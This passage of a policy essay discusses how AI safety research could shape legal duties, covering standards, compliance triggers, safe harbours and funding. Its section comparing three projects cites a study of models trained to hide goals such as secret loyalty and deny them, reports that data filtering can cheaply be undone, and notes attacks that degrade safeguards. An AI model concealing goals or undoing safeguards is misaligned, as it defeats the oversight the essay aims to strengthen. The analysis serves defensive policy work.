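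Outsiders also need access and permission to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That assessment covered how far AI speeds up research, but evaluators of safeguards could face the same problem.

Success rates alone can also be misleading because they count every breach equally. According to Anthropic, some attacks that can get past safeguards cut a model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. A criminal might therefore gain less from a breach than the success rate suggests, and evaluators could measure the difference.

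Defendants may argue that a safeguard wouldn't have worked for them, and results on other companies' models help rebut this. Such results also help an agency show that its test results are representative, as *National Lime* requires. Under California's SB 53, more than one company has to adopt a safeguard before it can become an "industry-consensus" practice.

Under SB 53, the state can enforce a developer's promise to use a safeguard only if it can tell when the developer has broken it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that "brittle" or robust safeguards, human oversight and training constraints are all evidence of whether a developer took reasonable care. That evidence has to survive until the case reaches court. A victim would also have a better chance of proving causation if researchers built a way to replay the attack on the same model with the missing filter added.

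*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a developer with weak safeguards shouldn't escape liability by blaming the criminal who got past them, and that this defence should cover only sophisticated attacks. A court that agreed would need to know which attacks were sophisticated, and researchers could help by reporting how a safeguard performs against amateurs and experts separately.

The requirement about patents comes mainly from the table saw case. European pollution law also treats a technique as available only if operators can reasonably access it. Secrecy is harder to deal with in AI because publishing a full list of successful attacks would help attackers as well as competitors. Developers could license the method freely and share the attacks only with evaluators and other developers.

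### Preparing standards before the law arrives

In 2022 Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung made an early case for this kind of work in *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*. (TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did.) They worried that governments regulating advanced AI would overlook good safety practices that nobody had identified, refined and legitimised in time. They proposed that people working on AI safety learn to influence standards bodies and start turning emerging practices into technical standards. They saw some urgency in this because standards bodies move slowly.

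Europe's experience since then supports the proposal, because late technical standards helped to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules. But the proposal needs practices worth standardising. Developers now have some for dealing with misuse, but far fewer for dealing with misaligned models.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) describes the usual path to legal standards as a simple four-step model in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, those practices inform standards, and governments write the standards into law. Technology forcing starts with the law instead, so the model fits safeguards that companies have some reason to try without being required to.

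In *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave researchers a more specific task. They wrote that legal scholars urgently need to study, and technical scholars to explain, which safety and security measures are "efficient and effective". They pointed out that legal expectations already rise with technology. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and what counts as reasonable has changed as information security has developed. They also cited the FTC's data-security cases.

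Cooper and colleagues also warned that explaining the measures once wouldn't be enough, because a new attack can defeat a defence that works today. They predicted that some future techniques would be so clearly effective that the law should expect developers to use them. They wrote that this would require better ways of measuring what AI systems do.

They were less convincing about what happens once the technology stabilizes. They thought concrete standards would then become possible, and that meeting them would be enough to count as reasonable. American courts have seldom accepted this, and *The T.J. Hooper* stands for the opposite. A researcher who helps write a standard shouldn't assume that it will protect the companies that follow it or limit what a later plaintiff can ask for.

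### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

O'Keefe returned to the problem of timing with Kevin Frazier in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. The two place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about how much to regulate AI. They expect AI systems to take over many of the tasks that make regulation expensive, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, attacking them to find weaknesses, watching for security incidents and filing reports. Some costs would remain, because software can't physically guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests.

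They propose that some laws take effect only once this has happened, through a clause they call an automatability trigger. Their example works as follows:

1. The legislature passes a law that would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without authorisation. It covers models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would help someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen, by raising the chance of success by 50% or cutting the cost by 50%. The law has no effect yet.
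2. Somebody builds an automated tool that can tell whether a model is covered.
3. The Secretary of Commerce decides whether the tool is good enough. It may miss no more than 1% of covered models and wrongly flag no more than 1% of others. Every affected company must be able to use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation. It must also produce a summary that a person can easily review.
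4. The law takes effect a month after the Secretary approves the tool.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these figures as an illustration. The price limit protects small companies as well as large ones, whereas most existing AI laws control costs by exempting developers below a certain size. With the clause in place, software companies also know in advance that they will have customers if they build the tool.

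The trigger limits only the cost of finding out whether the law applies to a model, so a law could pass this test and still make a company spend a lot on safeguards or lose a lot by not exporting.

The 1% limit on missed models would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool meets it, a tester would have to run the tool on about 300 dangerous models without a miss. There may not be 300 models that help amateurs to make pathogens, and nobody should build more just for the test. Experts would also have to determine whether each model is dangerous, using the slow manual evaluations that the tool is supposed to replace. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the sample clause leaves the decision to "reasonable discretion", but companies that disliked the law would then have grounds to sue.

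Existing tools are well short of this standard, although they do different jobs. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads a company's answers to a questionnaire and lists gaps in its compliance with the AI Act. The software scored 0.831 on a measure that combines the share of real gaps it finds with the share of its reported gaps that are real. The best alternative tested scored 0.533. If the two shares were equal, the software would miss about 17% of the real gaps, and about 17% of the gaps it reported would be wrong.

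*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined twelve publicly available tools, most of them questionnaires that don't use AI. The researchers tested eight of the tools on six imaginary AI systems, producing 48 reports. Many reports gave a risk level without establishing the user's legal role, and many recommendations only restated the law. The tools also covered cybersecurity and robustness less consistently than risk levels. Tao and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful only for early orientation and could create a false sense of compliance.

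AI tools are improving quickly, and they are needed for compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and argues that manual methods won't keep up as AI systems get larger and change more often.

But O'Keefe and Frazier themselves warn that a trigger could make a rule arrive too late, if dangerous abilities appear before the tools that make compliance cheap. They think whether to use one depends on whether policymakers worry more about regulating too early or too late. For a model that helps people make pathogens, regulating too late could be far worse, because nobody can recall a model after its release. A trigger therefore seems better suited to reporting and paperwork than to basic protection against catastrophe. A legislature could reduce the danger by fixing a date for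 the law to take effect even if no tool exists, as the European Commission first proposed for the high-risk rules. This would also reduce the incentive to stall that California's rule gave carmakers in the 1960s.

### Protecting companies that use an approved tool

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that properly use an approved compliance tool. In the mildest version, regulators would inspect those companies less often. In a stronger version, the companies would be presumed to have complied unless someone showed otherwise. In the strongest, using the tool would be conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits. A company that gave the tool misleading information would lose the protection. They would also want several competing suppliers of these tools, so that none could charge whatever it liked.

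*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar bargain that relies on people instead of software. Private bodies that the government authorises and oversees would certify developers that chose to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. Several such bodies would compete for developers, with safeguards to stop them competing on leniency.

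These bargains could get companies to adopt a cheap safeguard quickly, but they could also stop courts from requiring the next one. Suppose an approved tool checks for a filter that stops 80% of attacks, and a year later a 99% filter becomes just as cheap. A court bound by the conclusive version couldn't find a company negligent for keeping the old filter. Under the presumption, a plaintiff could still use the better filter to argue that the company was negligent. If a legislature wanted the conclusive version anyway, it could make each approval expire after a year.

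Regulators sometimes create a weak safe harbour without legislation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that regulators' enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed official guidance will only have to fix the problem for the future. The wording of the guidance therefore matters more to many companies than the wording of the law.

### From a paper to a requirement

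Replication usually has to come first. Activity monitors became much more useful to a regulator once Google and Reflection AI had built their own, because the companies could no longer say that the method suited only Claude. Academic researchers get little credit for repeating someone else's work, so replication is a good use of a funder's money. It also costs less when the original team releases its materials, as several of the teams discussed below did.

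Evaluators can then test the safeguard in a company's live product. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes such as Britain's are well placed to take the results to standards bodies, because they have technical staff, work internationally and can bring the parties together. The evaluation has to be thorough enough to rely on, and that depends partly on how much access evaluators have. After Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, Jurkovic and colleagues expected the terms of future reviews to differ from those of their own review.

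Standards bodies turn a tested safeguard into text that companies can follow. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* (2022) describes how European harmonised standards turn vague legal requirements into concrete technical ones. Drafters have to choose how specific to be, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests making that choice separately for legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. A law might require protection against weapons misuse, a regulation might set a maximum rate of successful attacks, and a voluntary standard might describe how to run the test. Naming a particular method in the law would be risky because the method could become less effective within months, as monitoring of models' written reasoning began to do in 2026.

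Researchers can influence a standard by designing the test as well as by building the safeguard. A good test lets any company prove that a cheaper method works equally well, so the people drafting the standard don't have to predict which method will turn out best.

Expert testimony is much faster because a plaintiff doesn't have to wait for a standard. Stephen Gass testified about his own table saw brake in *Osorio*, when almost no other company used one. An expert on AI safeguards would have to explain that the safeguard existed when the defendant released its model, what it would have cost the defendant, and why it would probably have stopped the attack. The defendant would question an inventor's motives, so an independent researcher who had replicated the work would make a better witness.

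Companies and regulators also have to revise existing codes. Signatories to the European code already accept that a more efficient way of reaching the same level of safety should count as an advance in the state of the art. A researcher with good data could ask the Commission and the signatories to consider it. In California, researchers would have to persuade developers, because a developer's duties change only when it rewrites its framework.

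This research also needs funding. Developers have a weak incentive to invent a safeguard that the law might then require, and may keep quiet about one they have. Prizes and purchase commitments pay people without that conflict of interest to do the work. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product not yet developed if it meets a published specification. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest subsidised computing time, curated data sets and early access to restricted AI models.

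A specification for a weapons filter could combine most of the requirements above. For example, a government could offer $20 million for a filter that adds no more than 1% to computing costs on three unrelated models, blocks no more than 1 in 2,000 harmless requests, and withstands independent attackers for six months. The winner would have to license it to everyone for free. Competitors would aim for those numbers, so the organisers would need to keep some of the attacks secret and change them between rounds.

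### Three projects

These requirements lead to different conclusions for a cheaper misuse classifier, the filtering of training data and the detection of hidden goals.

| Requirement | Cheaper misuse classifier | Filtering training data | Detecting hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable cost | Published as a percentage, easy to convert | About $11,500 for one small model | Cheap to run, but false accusations could be expensive |
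| Measured by outsiders | Yes | Partly, with evidence that users can undo it | Mostly on goals that researchers planted |
| Other companies' models | Three companies use the same basic method | Yes, from the next training run | Results vary with how the model was trained |
| Checkable | An auditor can attack the live service | Anyone can test a released model | An auditor can repeat the search, but there is no agreed pass mark |
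| Open to adopt | Method published, each company builds its own training data | Code, data and models released | Code, data and models released |

The misuse classifier is the safeguard closest to changing a legal duty. It already meets most of the requirements, and a company would struggle to argue that a 1% cost was unreasonable, so cutting the cost to 0.5% would hardly affect the law. Researchers could do more to raise legal standards by reducing refusals of legitimate scientific questions, measuring the cost for a small developer, or publishing a standard attack test that an auditor could run on any company's product.

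Filtering training data has an unusually clear price. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues needed to run their classifier on fewer than 10% of the documents, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. At $4 per processor-hour, that is about $11,500. Filtering should take an even smaller share of training computation for larger models, because the filter processes each document once regardless of model size. For a model ten times larger trained on the same text, the share falls to about a tenth.

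Undoing the filter is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable data could restore the knowledge missing from the *Deep Ignorance* models for less than $100 in computing. They ran their own experiments on models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, and this effect grew with model size. Predictions for other proteins changed little. Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

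A safeguard that costs $11,500 to install can cost less than $100 to remove, which weakens the case for filtering as protection against experts. Filtering could still stop people who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, and at $11,500 it doesn't have to stop many of them to be worth requiring. A victim trying to prove causation could plausibly argue that filtering would have stopped an amateur, but would find this much harder if the attacker was a trained biologist with programming experience.

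Industry custom is also moving towards filtering training data. Maiwald and colleagues describe it as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models, and the developers of two leading biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, removed viral data before training the versions they released. A developer that released a biological model without filtering would soon have to explain why. Since filtering is already cheap, the most useful research now would make it harder to undo.

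Detecting hidden goals is the area of research furthest from changing a legal duty. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and 58% using the best tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

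The tool helped most with the easiest models. Its gains largely disappeared when Sheshadri and colleagues had taught the behaviour through example conversations and used the stronger method of training against confession. Tools that read a model's internal activations did worse overall than the best conversational ones. Some tools found useful evidence when tested alone, but the investigator did not use it well.

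The investigator's 58% success rate doesn't show that its findings would meet a court's "more likely than not" test. Every model in the experiment had a hidden goal, so the experiment didn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that the investigator flags 58% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 29 models correctly and 95 wrongly. A regulator couldn't block a release on that evidence alone. Planted goals may also be easier or harder to find than goals that arise by accident in training.

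Of the alignment projects that could raise legal standards, a reliable test for hidden goals would matter most if it worked. METR's reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities when they judged the risk low, and those limits won't last. The test would also give regulators something like the tailpipe test that made the 1970 limits on car emissions enforceable. They could then set a strict limit and let developers find the cheapest way to meet it. Until such a test exists, regulators will find it hard to require cheaper alignment methods, because nobody can show that a company needs them or that they have worked.

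### When cost is the wrong target

A funder who applied these requirements strictly would prefer weapons filters to research on hidden goals, because filters already have prices and error rates. The field would get better at what it can already do and neglect the most important problem. This objection is serious because researchers and companies both benefit from a measurable target, and a company that scores well on one can present itself as safe.

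The requirements do less damage if funders use them to decide what a project needs next rather than which projects to support. A filter that works needs to be made cheaper or tested more widely. A method for finding hidden goals needs to be tested on models that have none, and by outsiders who don't know which models have them. Those tests wouldn't make the method cheaper, but they could eventually let a regulator require it. Some research is too early even for this, and funders should judge it on whether it explains how models work. The objection still applies to funding that directly follows legal requirements. Companies will mostly pay for what a regulator or a jury is likely to ask about, so governments and charities have more reason to pay for the rest.

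Even for a filter that works, making it more effective may be a better goal than making it cheaper. In the earlier example, a $100,000 filter stops 40% of incidents, with an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Halving its price would save $50,000. Raising its success rate to 60% at the same price would avert another $100,000 of harm and let a typical victim argue that the filter would probably have prevented the injury.

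Cost reduction is also the wrong target when:

- the safeguard is already cheap enough to require, like the newest weapons classifiers
- nobody has shown that it works, as with the truck brakes of 1975
- a patent keeps the price up, in which case a free licence would do more than better engineering
- the safeguard is losing its effect as models improve, as monitoring of written reasoning seems to be
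- the law requires only what a company has promised, in which case somebody has to change the promise or the law
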